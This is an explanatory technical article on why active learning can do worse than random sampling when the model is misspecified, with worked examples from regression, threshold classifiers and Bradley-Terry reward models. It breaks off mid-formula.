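# When active querying performs worse than random sampling under a wrong model

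## What is active querying, and what does it mean for the model to be wrong?

In active querying, the learner (the program being trained) chooses which cases get labelled for its training data. Machine-learning researchers usually call this active learning. It is useful because raw data are often easy to collect, while each label takes a person's time. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, whose roughly 15 million pictures took 48,940 annotators more than two years to label.

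Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* mentions a laboratory that has descriptions of many molecules and wants to know which of them bind to a particular target. Describing a molecule costs almost nothing, but finding out whether it binds takes an assay. Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 descriptions and a label budget of 200, meaning it can pay for 200 assays. It could test 200 molecules drawn at random and fit a classifier to the results. This is random sampling, the baseline for judging other methods. Or it could test a few molecules at random, fit a rough classifier, use that classifier to choose the next molecule to test, refit, and repeat until it has used all 200 assays.

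The model needs to be accurate on the molecules the laboratory will screen, regardless of which ones it tested. The target distribution is the distribution of cases on which people will use and judge the finished model. A random sample resembles this distribution because it is drawn from it, but an actively chosen sample resembles it less and less as querying continues. Dasgupta calls the resulting sampling bias "the most fundamental challenge posed by active learning".

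A query rule determines which case to label next. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case whose label is least certain under the current model. For a yes-or-no classifier, that is the case with a predicted probability closest to one half.

Another rule, expected information gain, is used by Bayesian learners, which assign a probability to every possible setting of their parameters and revise those probabilities after each answer. For each available question, the learner computes how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty about the parameters. It averages these reductions, weighting each answer by its probability under the current model, and asks the question with the largest average. Uncertainty sampling would choose to ask about a coin flip because nothing is less predictable, but expected information gain would not, because the outcome carries no information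 about the parameters. Both rules depend on the learner's own model.

### The promise: a threshold on a line

Suppose a molecule binds exactly when a single measurement of it exceeds some cutoff. If we rank the molecules by that measurement and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1, an error of e in the cutoff misclassifies a fraction e of the molecules.

After n random assays, the laboratory knows that the cutoff lies between the highest non-binder and the lowest binder it has tested. That gap is about 2/n wide on average, so locating the cutoff to within e takes on the order of 1/e labels. After the full budget of 200 assays, the gap still contains about 1,000 molecules.

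Binary search needs far fewer labels than random sampling. It first tests the molecule at 0.5. If that molecule binds, the cutoff lies below 0.5 and the search tests 0.25 next; otherwise it tests 0.75. Each assay halves the interval that could contain the cutoff, so locating it to within e takes about log₂(1/e) labels. Seventeen assays are enough to place the cutoff exactly among 100,000 molecules, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Dasgupta gives an example where random sampling needs a million labels and binary search needs about 20. If every cutoff is equally likely at the start, uncertainty sampling and expected information gain both reproduce this search, because the midpoint's label is both the hardest to predict and the most informative.

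Each step of the search discards half of what remains based on a single answer, which is safe only if some threshold separates the labels without error.

The saving in labels can disappear even when the model is right. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta lets the positive cases occupy an interval on the line instead of everything above a cutoff. If that interval holds only a fraction e of the cases, the learner needs on the order of 1/e labels to find it before any halving can begin, whatever query rule it uses. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, therefore wrote that large savings were known to be possible only "in certain special cases", including thresholds. On the small interval, active querying only loses its advantage, and something else usually has to go wrong for it to do lasting harm.

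### When no member of the class fits

A learner searches only the rules in its model class, such as all cutoffs on a line. The model is wrong, or misspecified, when no rule in the class matches the process that produces the data.

Now suppose that molecules bind above 0.2, except in a band from 0.45 to 0.55. No single cutoff describes this. The best fit, meaning the member of the class with the lowest loss on the target distribution, is a cutoff of 0.2, which is wrong only on the band, or 10% of the molecules. A learner's limit fit is the member it approaches as its number of labels grows without bound. If the learner labels molecules at random and keeps the cutoff with the fewest mistakes, its limit fit is the best fit. Under active querying, the limit fit can be a different cutoff, because the labeled molecules no longer follow the target distribution.

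A wrong model is different from noisy data. If the laboratory's assays give the wrong reading one time in ten, a model that predicts a 90% chance of a positive reading above the cutoff and a 10% chance below it may be exactly right, even though it can't predict every reading. Theorists who study classification often don't distinguish the two. They call the easy case, in which some member of the class makes no mistakes, separable or realizable, and they call every other case non-separable, whether the cause is noise or a wrong model.

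In that harder case, the exponential saving in labels is generally lost, but some saving remains. Suppose the best-fitting classifier has error ν and one is willing to accept extra error ε. By the bounds in Dasgupta's survey, a careful active learner needs about ν²/ε² labels and random sampling about ν/ε², leaving out constants, lower-order terms and a factor that depends on the problem. With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, that is 100 labels against 1,000. The careful learner keeps every classifier that does nearly as well as the best one on the labels so far, and requests labels only for points on which those classifiers disagree.

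For two decades it was unclear whether every model class could benefit in this way. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) showed that they all can. The leading term in the number of labels an optimal active learner needs is always smaller than under random sampling, by a factor proportional to ν. Active querying can therefore help even when the model is wrong, but this depends on the query rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that many earlier methods may never reach the best predictor when no member of the class separates the data, even with an unlimited label budget. Uncertainty sampling is especially vulnerable because it chooses queries using only the current model and ignores others that fit nearly as well.

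### Comparisons instead of labels

Much human feedback does not come as labels. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in 1928 for chess, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each item i has one score s(i), and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

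P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. The formula also requires that if A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A beats C six times for every loss.

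The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by taking a weighted sum of a case's features and passing it through the same S-shaped function. Each comparison is one case. With three items, A, B and C, the comparison of A with C becomes the row (1, 0, −1), the outcome is "yes" if the judge chose A, and the weights to be estimated are the three scores. The weighted sum is then s(A) − s(C), as the formula requires. If the score is a weighted sum of an item's features, say length and politeness, the row instead holds A's length minus C's length and A's politeness minus C's politeness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this second version to Springall (1973).

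Results about logistic regression therefore carry over to comparisons. Choosing a pair to show a judge is equivalent to choosing a row of feature differences to label, and uncertainty sampling picks pairs with nearly equal predicted scores. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes both this rule and one that chooses pairs by expected information gain. The equivalence is exact when the features are fixed. In a neural network that learns its features during training, it holds only for the last layer with the features held fixed, which is where Shen and colleagues apply the classical theory.

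In language-model training, the main use of all this is the reward model, which is fitted to human comparisons and scores responses. Its scores then guide the training of another model. In the usual construction, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and adjust it so that the response the annotator chose scores higher than the one the annotator rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Alternatives include reward models that write a critique before giving a score, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents the Bradley-Terry design as standard.

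Reward models depend on the Bradley-Terry formula more than league tables do. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot ranking with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model must score it almost entirely from what it has learned about other responses. They also give one set of assumptions under which the formula holds: each response has a fixed worth given its prompt, each annotator judges by that worth plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair. Human preferences may not fit the formula. For example, if most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match those preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified.

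### Three meanings of "worse than random"

The claim that an active learner does worse than random sampling can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Performing worse can mean having higher error at the same label budget, for example when both learners get 200 labels and are tested on fresh cases from the target distribution. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) contains a small example. The experimenters generated data from a cubic curve and fitted a model too simple to follow it. Two query rules proposed in the paper generally performed well, but both did worse than random sampling when tuned to favour informative cases heavily over representative ones. Such a result applies only to the label budget at which it was measured, because the same learner may do worse than random sampling with 50 labels but better with 500.

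Performing worse can also mean having a worse limit fit, which no label budget can fix. For example, when binary search is run on the untidy molecules, the first assay, at 0.5, falls in the band of non-binders. The search then discards everything below 0.5, including the best cutoff, and converges to 0.55. That cutoff misclassifies 25% of the molecules, while random sampling converges to 10% error. Dasgupta gives a comparable case in which a learner ends at 5% error, however many labels it requests, although its class contains a classifier with 2.5% error. A worse limit fit implies higher error at every sufficiently large budget. But higher error at a given budget does not imply a worse limit fit, because a query rule can waste its first hundred labels and still reach the best fit. A short experiment can also miss a bad limit, since a learner converging to one may be ahead of random sampling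 for a while.

The last meaning is that the model's reported confidence, the stated or implied certainty of its output, is higher than its data justify. This can happen without any loss of accuracy, as when a ranking is roughly right but its error bars are far too narrow. It can also accompany a bad fit and hide it. After 17 assays, binary search has narrowed its cutoff to a single molecule out of 100,000, but the best cutoff is about 35,000 molecules away. The 17 results don't reveal the error because they are all consistent with the chosen cutoff. In a random sample of 200, about 20 results would contradict even the best cutoff, so the laboratory would know that something was wrong with its model.

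## How can better-chosen data lead to a worse fit?

Binary search failed on the untidy molecules because an early answer made it discard the best cutoff. A learner can also reach the wrong fit without discarding anything, even if it picks all its questions before seeing any answers. One example is fitting a straight line to a curve, where we can calculate every error by hand.

### A straight line through a curve

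Suppose the truth is y = x², and each label equals the true value plus random noise with mean zero and variance s. The target distribution of x is uniform between −1 and 1. The learner wrongly assumes a straight line, a + bx, and fits it by least squares, choosing a and b to minimise the sum of squared differences between the line and the labels. It can request up to n labels and may choose the x for each one.

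If the truth really were a line, noise would be the only source of error. Noise shifts the fitted line up or down and also tilts it. The shift depends only on n, but the tilt gets smaller as the labels move further apart. Let c be the average of x² over the chosen points, and suppose those points are symmetric about zero. The variance of the line's height at x is then

(s/n)(1 + x²/c).

Under the target distribution x² averages 1/3, so noise adds (s/n)(1 + 1/(3c)) to the average squared error. The largest possible c is 1, which the learner gets by placing half its labels at −1 and half at 1. Noise then adds 4s/(3n). Under random sampling c is close to 1/3, and noise adds about 2s/n. Choosing the labels therefore reduces the noise error by a third, and no other placement within the interval reduces it more. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) gives the same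 half-and-half split to minimise variance when fitting a line. The formula also implies that the line's height is always least certain at the two ends, so a learner that queried wherever its prediction was least certain would also query there.

But the truth is a curve, and its height is 1 at both ends. As the labels accumulate, the fitted line settles on the constant 1, a flat line that touches the curve at −1 and 1 and lies above it everywhere else. Its squared error is the average of (1 − x²)²:

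1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, or about 0.533.

The best fit is also flat, but it lies at the curve's average height, 1/3. Its squared error is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089. Random sampling converges to this line, so in the limit, the chosen labels give six times the error of random sampling.

For any symmetric placement, the limit fit is the constant c, and its error is 4/45 + (c − 1/3)². Moving the labels outwards raises c, which reduces the noise but moves the limit fit away from 1/3.

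### Why a small budget hides the damage

Adding the noise to the permanent error gives the total for each method:

- chosen labels: 8/15 + 4s/3n
- random sampling: 4/45 + 2s/n

The chosen labels save 2s/3n in noise and cost an extra 4/9 in permanent error. They win only while the saving exceeds the cost, which means while n is below about 1.5s. (The random labels' exact positions vary by chance, and this adds smaller terms that raise the crossover by a handful of labels.)

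If s is 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, while the curve only rises from 0 to 1. The average squared errors are then as follows.

| Labels | Chosen labels | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 4.09 |
| 150 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

An experimenter who stopped at 100 labels would find active querying about 11% ahead of random sampling and might recommend it for a project with 10,000 labels, where its error is five times that of random sampling. With less noise, active querying falls behind after fewer labels. If s is 1, it does worse than random sampling at any budget beyond the first few labels.

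The chosen labels also hide the curve, because they form two groups, one at each end, and a line can always pass through both group averages. The remaining gaps between the line and the labels are pure noise, however many labels are collected, so no test of those gaps can show that the model is wrong.

Evidence of the curve builds up slowly in a random sample. Suppose the experimenter adds an x² term to the model and estimates its coefficient from n random labels. The true coefficient is 1, and the standard error of the estimate is about √(45s/4n). The coefficient is two standard errors above zero only when n reaches 45s, which is 4,500 labels in this example and thirty times the crossover. Between the crossover and that point, the chosen labels already do worse than random ones, but a random sample of the same size would often be too small to reveal the curve.

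### Designs that guard against bias

Statisticians call a plan for where to take measurements a design, and they worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1950s, most of their theory dealt only with noise. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, instead assumed that every model is somewhat wrong. They split the expected squared error into "variance error", which comes from noise, and "bias error", which arises because the model can't match the truth. Wiens credits them with largely starting the theory of designs that remain good when the model is wrong.

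Their opening example is a line fitted to a quadratic between −1 and 1. They describe each design by its spread, the root-mean-square distance of its points from the centre, which is √c in the notation above. If noise is the only concern, the spread should be as large as possible, which is 1. If bias is the only concern, it should be 0.58, the same as for a uniform distribution. The best spread is 0.62 when noise and bias contribute equally to the error, and 0.72 when noise contributes four times as much as bias. Both values are closer to 0.58 than to 1. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore the noise.

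For the curve y = x² with s = 100, the best spread is 0.72 at about 330 labels and 0.62 at about 2,000. Putting every label at the ends is the best symmetric design only up to 25 labels. Between 25 and 150 labels, it still beats random sampling, but a narrower design beats both.

Box and Draper also proved a general result for fitting a polynomial of degree d₁ when the true function is a polynomial of higher degree d₂. The average bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of a uniform distribution over the region up to order d₁ + d₂. For a line fitted to a quadratic, these are the averages of x, x² and x³. A design with half its labels at −0.58 and half at 0.58 matches them, and its limit fit is the best fit, 1/3. Concentrating labels on a few points is therefore not harmful in itself.

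However, this design protects only against the kind of misfit its author anticipated. If the truth were x⁴, the fitted constant would be 1/9, while the best constant is 1/5. The curve would also be as undetectable as it is with the design at the ends. Box and Draper treated detecting misfit as a separate requirement. For a line, it calls for a large average of x⁴, which means placing some labels near the centre and others further out. Random sampling from the target distribution matches all its moments, apart from chance variation, without anyone having to guess the form of the misfit in advance.

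### How wrong can the model be?

All models are wrong to some degree, so it matters how much misfit a variance-minimising design can tolerate. If the curve is shallower, y = δx² with δ small, the extra permanent error falls to 4δ²/9 and the crossover rises to 1.5s/δ². Making the curve one tenth as tall therefore keeps the chosen labels ahead of random ones for a hundred times as many labels.

*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) shows that the same trade-off holds for linear regression in general. The true function equals the best fit plus δ times a leftover function of fixed size, which no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce. Under ordinary least squares, a design that differs from the target distribution can add a bias error of order δ² that does not shrink as labels accumulate, while the noise error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of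 labels. Choosing a design by variance alone is therefore justified only if δ shrinks faster than 1/√n. In practice δ stays fixed as n grows, so every imperfect model eventually fails this condition.

Sugiyama proposed multiplying each squared gap by its importance weight, which is the case's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability of being queried. The added bias then falls to order δ²/n and shrinks along with the noise as n grows, so δ only needs to be small.

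Sugiyama (2006) tested the older variance-only method and the weighted method in *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* by fitting a quadratic to 100 noisy labels. The true curve was a quadratic plus a cubic part of adjustable size. The target distribution was bell-shaped, and each method set how much wider or narrower than this to spread its labels. With no cubic part, the variance-only method had an average squared error of 0.0013, against 0.0031 for random sampling. With a cubic part of size 0.05, its error was 0.124 against 0.006, about twenty times as high. The paper states that this number is not a typo. The weighted method had a lower error than random sampling in both cases, with 0.0046 in the second.

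The misfit that caused this was only a sixth of the noise's standard deviation. Its effect was large because a design lowers variance by spreading labels widely, and a cubic departs fastest from a quadratic far from the centre. In the 2005 experiments, Sugiyama added a cubic term so slight that the curves with and without it looked nearly the same. The older method already did worse than random sampling, with an error of 0.0033 against 0.0026.

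The damage is smaller when the learner must choose from a fixed pool of cases. Sugiyama and Nakajima (2009), in *Pool-based active learning in approximate linear regression*, repeated the test with a pool of 1,000 cases drawn from the target distribution, from which each method picked 100. The older method had the lowest average error under a correct model. At the largest misfit, 0.06, its error beyond the unavoidable part was 0.0049, less than a fifth higher than the 0.0041 for random sampling. The gap is probably small because such a pool contains few extreme cases.

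Several criteria share this flaw. Designers may minimise the average variance of the predictions, the summed variance of the parameters (A-optimality), or the determinant of the parameters' covariance matrix (D-optimality). Sugiyama and Nakajima point out that all three ignore bias. For a straight line fitted between −1 and 1, all three put half the labels at each end.

On eight benchmark regression data sets with 300 labels each, Sugiyama found that the older method beat every alternative on three. On the other five, it was about as accurate as random sampling or clearly worse, and in the worst case its error was 0.0030, compared with 0.0018 for random sampling. The 2005 paper reports the same split. Sugiyama guessed that the model was almost correct in the three successes. The experiments did not test this guess, but they suggest that twentyfold losses are not typical outside constructed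 examples.

### The shape of the misfit matters as well as its size

Two misfits of equal size can have very different effects, and Wiens considers the worst one. For a line measured at 40 evenly spaced points, labelling only the two ends gives about a third less variance than spreading the labels evenly. But the worst misfit of a given size causes 20 times as much squared error under the end-point design as under the even one. The even design minimises this worst-case error.

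Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, average over misfits instead, and their result seems to support the variance-minimising approach. Their learner must choose which cases in a large pool to label before seeing any answers. They prove that, averaged over all possible misfits of a given size, the best choice is still the one that minimises the variance of the predictions.

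The result depends on what an average misfit looks like. A misfit can be written as a list of gaps between the truth and the best fit, one for each case in the pool, and the theorem treats every list of the same overall size as equally likely. With 100,000 cases, nearly all of these lists have no pattern, and the gaps for two neighbouring cases are unrelated. A patternless misfit behaves like extra noise, and the formula of Kong and colleagues adds it to the noise variance. Real misfits usually have some pattern, because they come from a missing curve, threshold or interaction. In the x² example, the misfit is a smooth curve with a gap of +2/3 at both ends, so every label the learner requests there is off in the same direction and more labels don't average it out.

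Their simulations show the difference. In one set, the misfit was a rapidly oscillating sine function of 15 features. With 100 labels from a pool of 100,000, their method had an excess error of about 0.02 relative to a fit on the whole pool, compared with about 0.2 for random sampling. In another set, the true value jumped by a fixed amount whenever the first feature exceeded 1. Their method's excess error was 0.39 with 100 labels and still 0.27 with 1,000. For the three smoother misfits they tried, ten times as many labels cut its excess error by a factor of four to ten.

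Kong and colleagues did not report random sampling for the jump. Random sampling converges to the best fit, so its excess error should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, that error was about 0.02 for the sine. They acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee for a particular structured misfit, and their tests on real data don't resolve this. To create repeated trials, they fitted a line to all the data, shuffled the gaps between the line and the labels, and added them back. Shuffling breaks the link between a case's features and its gap, which removes most of the pattern that would cause trouble.

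### What the limit fit depends on

Bach's 2006 paper *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* gives a rule that covers these cases and many others. A generalised linear model takes a weighted sum of a case's features and turns it into a probability distribution over outcomes. Ordinary linear regression and logistic regression are both examples, so the rule also applies to Bradley-Terry models with fixed features.

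Suppose the learner draws its i-th case from a query distribution qᵢ, independently of the others, and multiplies that case's loss by a weight wᵢ. Let θₙ be the parameters that minimise the expected weighted loss,

Σᵢ E[wᵢ(x) · loss(y, x, θ)], with x drawn from qᵢ and y from the true process.

The gap between the learner's estimate and θₙ goes to zero as labels accumulate (Bach, Proposition 1). The estimate's bias relative to θₙ and its variance are both of order 1/n. These results require the weights and query probabilities to be positive everywhere, their product to converge, and the average squared weight to stay bounded.

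More labels bring the estimate closer to θₙ, the best fit for the weighted mix of cases the learner queried. But θₙ generally differs from θ₀, the best fit on the target distribution. An unweighted learner therefore converges to a fit that depends on the query distribution.

One can see why from the condition that defines the limit. For an unweighted learner it is

average over queried cases of [x · (model's expected outcome − true expected outcome)] = 0.

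A wrong model predicts too high for some cases and too low for others, and the fit balances these errors against each other. The query distribution determines how much each error counts. For the line and the curve, the fit sets the line's height to the average of x² over the queries, which is 1/3 for uniform queries and 1 for queries at the ends. Adding a small share of random queries without weights helps little. If the learner chose a tenth of its queries at random and the rest at the ends, the line's height would be 0.93 and its error would be 0.45 instead of 0.53.

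Bach identifies two conditions under which the limit fit equals the best fit. One is that the model is correct. The true parameters then make the bracket zero for every case separately, so any query distribution leads to the same answer. This is why designers who trust their model can safely minimise variance alone.

If the model is wrong, importance weights have the same effect, though they usually make the estimate noisier. A case that the learner queries three times as often as it occurs in the target distribution gets a weight of one third. With weights set this way, the weight times the query probability equals the target probability everywhere, so the learner minimises the loss on the target distribution. This requires the query probabilities to be positive. If a learner queries labels only at −1 and 1, weighting can't correct the fit because there are no data from the middle of the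 interval to reweight.

Most active learners choose each query based on the answers so far, so their queries aren't independent. Bach extended part of the theory to such learners, but the proof covers only correct models with importance weights. The paper uses simulations rather than a proof to study uncertainty sampling under a wrong model.

In these simulations, Bach generated points in a plane from overlapping clusters, assigned them to two or three classes, and fitted logistic models to at most 100 labels. The comparison included uncertainty sampling, a rule that minimises the variance of the parameters, and a rule that picks the case expected to most reduce the model's own estimate of its prediction error. All three did worse than random sampling and converged to the wrong parameters. A method that chose its query distribution and weights to allow for misfit outperformed random sampling.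 The evidence is limited because the data were synthetic and each curve averages only ten runs.

Bach also mapped how much one more unweighted label at each point of the plane would be expected to improve the fit. The most useful points lay close to the line where the two classes were equally likely under the best-fitting model, which is where uncertainty sampling selects points. But where that line crossed the central cluster, another label was expected to make the classifier worse.

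## Why can a classifier that queries near its own boundary get stuck?

By Bach's rule, an unweighted learner's limit fit depends on which cases it queries. Under uncertainty sampling the reverse also holds, because the current fit determines the next query. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, describe the usual procedure for logistic regression:

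1. The learner buys labels for a small random sample, the seed, and fits a model to it.
2. It picks the unlabelled case nearest the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is one half and the model's answer changes from no to yes.
3. It buys that label and refits the model to all the labels it has so far.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label budget runs out.

Only the seed set resembles the target distribution. In Mussmann and Liang's experiments, the seed had 100 labels out of a budget of 1,000, so 90% of the labels came from points near the boundary at the time of each query. If the seed puts the boundary in a bad place, later queries stay near it, and training on those labels may not move it.

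### A boundary that confirms itself

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows this with four groups of cases on a line. The learner must choose a cutoff and answer "no" below it and "yes" above it. The paper gives the order and sizes of the groups but not their exact positions, so the positions below are assumed.

| Group | Share of cases | Position | Correct answer |
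|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 to 1 | no |
| B | 5% | 1.1 to 1.3 | yes |
| C | 5% | 4 to 6 | no below 5, yes above |
| D | 45% | 9 to 10 | yes |

The best cutoff lies between A and B. It misclassifies only the lower half of C, which is 2.5% of cases. A cutoff at 5 classifies C correctly but misclassifies all of B, so its error is 5%.

Suppose all ten seed labels come from A and D, which happens 35% of the time. The highest "no" is at 0.9 and the lowest "yes" is at 9.3. The learner puts its cutoff halfway between them, at 5.1, and queries the case there. The answer is "yes", so the cutoff moves to 3.0. The nearest case in B is 1.7 away, but the edge of C is only 1.0 away, so the learner queries the case at 4.0 and gets a "no". From then on, the cutoff stays between 4.0 and 5.1. The next four queries, at 4.55, 4.83, 4.96 and 5.03, narrow that range, and the cutoff converges to 5. The learner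 never queries B, and even infinitely many labels would leave it at twice the attainable error.

A learner that queries only near its own boundary gets no labels from B, a region far from that boundary, so its confidence about B comes entirely from its model. Ignoring B is safe only if some cutoff separates the labels perfectly, as binary search assumes.

The best cutoff is just as stable as the bad one. If the seed had included a case from B and none from C, the learner would have put its cutoff between A and B, queried the edges of those two groups, and kept the cutoff there. The same rule on the same data can therefore end at 2.5% or 5% error, depending on the seed.

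With these positions, the learner almost always gets stuck if its seed misses B. That happens 60% of the time with 10 seed labels, 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100. A larger seed helps less when the groups are smaller. If B and C were each a tenth of their size, 100 seed labels would miss B 61% of the time, although the damage would also be a tenth as large. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse in data with many features, because such a group could go unnoticed in more places.

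Random sampling does not get stuck this way. Among 200 random labels, about ten come from B and five from the lower half of C. The cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on these 200 labels is the better one about nine times in ten.

### When the learner seeks out a rare group

B caused problems because the learner never queried it, but a rare group can also cause problems when the learner queries it unusually often. In *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a rule called COPS, which draws cases at random with probability proportional to an uncertainty score. For a yes-or-no logistic model with predicted probability p, the score is √(p(1 − p)) multiplied by a measure of how thinly the data cover cases of that kind. COPS then gives each label an importance weight to correct for the unequal selection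 probabilities.

The simulation has three groups of cases, and each case has two features. The true log-odds of a "yes" are twice the sum of the features, except in the rare group, where a misfit of adjustable size shifts them.

| Features | Number of cases | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1,000 | 88% with no misfit, 73% at −1, 27% at −3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 100,000 | 60% |
| (0, 1) | 100,000 | 88% |

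Each method selected 1,000 of the 201,000 cases and fitted a logistic model without the misfit term. Random sampling draws about five cases from the rare group. When there is no misfit, COPS draws about 30 by the formula for the optimal score, and it had a lower error than random sampling. Its performance fell quickly as the misfit grew, and at −3, the largest of the three sizes tested, it did worse than random sampling. At that size, capping the score so that no case was much more likely to be drawn than the others gave better results than either method.

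This failure differs from the one in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. A learner that queried only near its boundary would mostly skip the rare group, whose predicted probability is 88%, and query the group at 60%. The importance weights should also lead COPS and random sampling to the same fit as labels accumulate, so the reversal is evidence of higher error at 1,000 labels, not of a worse fit in the limit. Lin and colleagues also scored the models on data without the misfit, so the rare group acted more like a batch of corrupted training labels than like part of the target distribution.

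The simulation was meant to explain a failure on real images. In the journal version of *Optimal Sample Selection*, a network trained on 600 pictures of planes and cars chosen by COPS reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 88.3% for randomly chosen pictures. In that test, COPS had access to the labels before choosing, which an active learner doesn't. The paper conjectures that misfit in sparse regions caused the failure, and the simulation supports this only by showing that such misfit can make the selection rule perform worse than random sampling.

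The rule seems to choose more wrong labels when it has access to the labels. In Lin and colleagues' test on images with human labelling errors, 13.1% of the labels it chose with access were wrong, compared with 8.7% under random sampling. Without access, the figures were 9.3% and 9.1%.

### A wrong model also shrinks the saving

A wrong model can leave active querying with little advantage over random sampling, even if both reach the same fit. Mussmann and Liang measured the saving from uncertainty sampling as the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error, divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. In one example, the data formed two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. When the clusters were far apart, uncertainty sampling needed about 200 labels to match 1,000 random ones. When they overlapped so heavily that even the best boundary misclassified about 21%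 of cases, the saving never reached 10%.

In logistic regression, the information a label gives about the boundary's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 for a case on the boundary and about 0.01 for a case with a predicted probability of 99%. If the best classifier is nearly always right, most random labels go to cases the model already predicts confidently, so labels near the boundary are much more informative. If it is often wrong, a typical random case is nearly as informative as one on the boundary.

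This gives a formula. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning that among cases to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", 70% are "yes". Its error E is then the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. Since p(1 − p) always lies between half that smaller number and the whole of it, the average of p(1 − p) lies between E/2 and E. Dividing 0.25 by this average gives the saving:

1/(4E) < saving < 1/(2E).

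| Error of the best-fitting classifier | Predicted saving |
|---|---|
| 1% | 25 to 50 times |
| 5% | 5 to 10 times |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 25% | 1 to 2 times |

Mussmann and Liang proved these bounds in the limit of many labels, under further conditions on the shape of the data. Their proof covers a simplified learner that fits a boundary to the seed, then picks a small share of the remaining points to label at random and the rest from near that boundary.

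In tests of ordinary uncertainty sampling on 21 public data sets, the saving had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error, 1/E, and was at least threefold wherever the error was below 10%. Results quoted for deep networks follow the same order, with a sixfold saving at 1% error, twofold at 10% and none at 35%. The sixfold saving is well below the 25- to 50-fold that the formula gives at 1% error, but the formula was derived for logistic regression.

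The formula doesn't distinguish error caused by noise from error caused by a wrong model. Suppose 2% of labels are pure noise and a flexible classifier could reach 2% error, but the learner uses a straight boundary and can't get below 15%. The predicted saving falls from 12.5–25 times to 1.7–3.3 times. Most of the benefit is lost even when the learner finds the best straight boundary.

Mussmann and Liang deliberately left that pull out of their analysis by assuming that the model is right in a thin band around the best boundary, which ensures that both methods have the same limit. They note that without this assumption the saving would tend to zero or infinity, because one method would never reach the other's final error. A low error therefore doesn't guarantee a saving. In the four-group example, the best cutoff has 2.5% error, for which the formula gives a saving of 10 to 20 times, but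 uncertainty sampling may never find that cutoff.

The pull can also help. Mussmann and Liang excluded two data sets on which uncertainty sampling's final error was at least one percentage point lower than that of a model trained on all the data. This can happen because logistic regression minimises logistic loss rather than the number of mistakes, so a model fitted mostly to cases near the boundary sometimes makes fewer mistakes.

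### What theory offers when no classifier is perfect

Agnostic active learning does not assume that some member of the class classifies every case correctly. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) gives a method that works for any data distribution and any class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. This method is the careful learner in Dasgupta's survey. It receives cases one at a time in random order and requests a label only when its remaining candidates, the near-best classifiers, disagree about a case. If they all agree, it adds the case to its data with the label they agree on.

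In the four-group example, a seed drawn only from A and D leaves every cutoff between the two groups as a candidate. These candidates disagree about B, so the learner queries cases from B when they arrive. It infers labels for cases from A and D and keeps them in the data at their natural frequency, so the sample still follows the target distribution. Some inferred labels may be wrong, but every remaining candidate gives the same answer on those cases, so the errors don't change which candidate looks best.

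The best cutoff and the cutoff at 5 disagree only on B and the lower half of C, and the best cutoff is right on two thirds of those cases. Showing that this share is two standard errors above one half takes about 32 labels from the disputed cases. Random sampling would need about 430 labels to collect those 32. A learner that queried everything in B and C, and nothing in A and D after the seed, would need about 43. The actual algorithm would need more because it uses more cautious error margins.

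The general guarantee has the same form. With ν again the best classifier's error, ε the accepted extra error and d the VC dimension, and leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the method needs at most about

θ(d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

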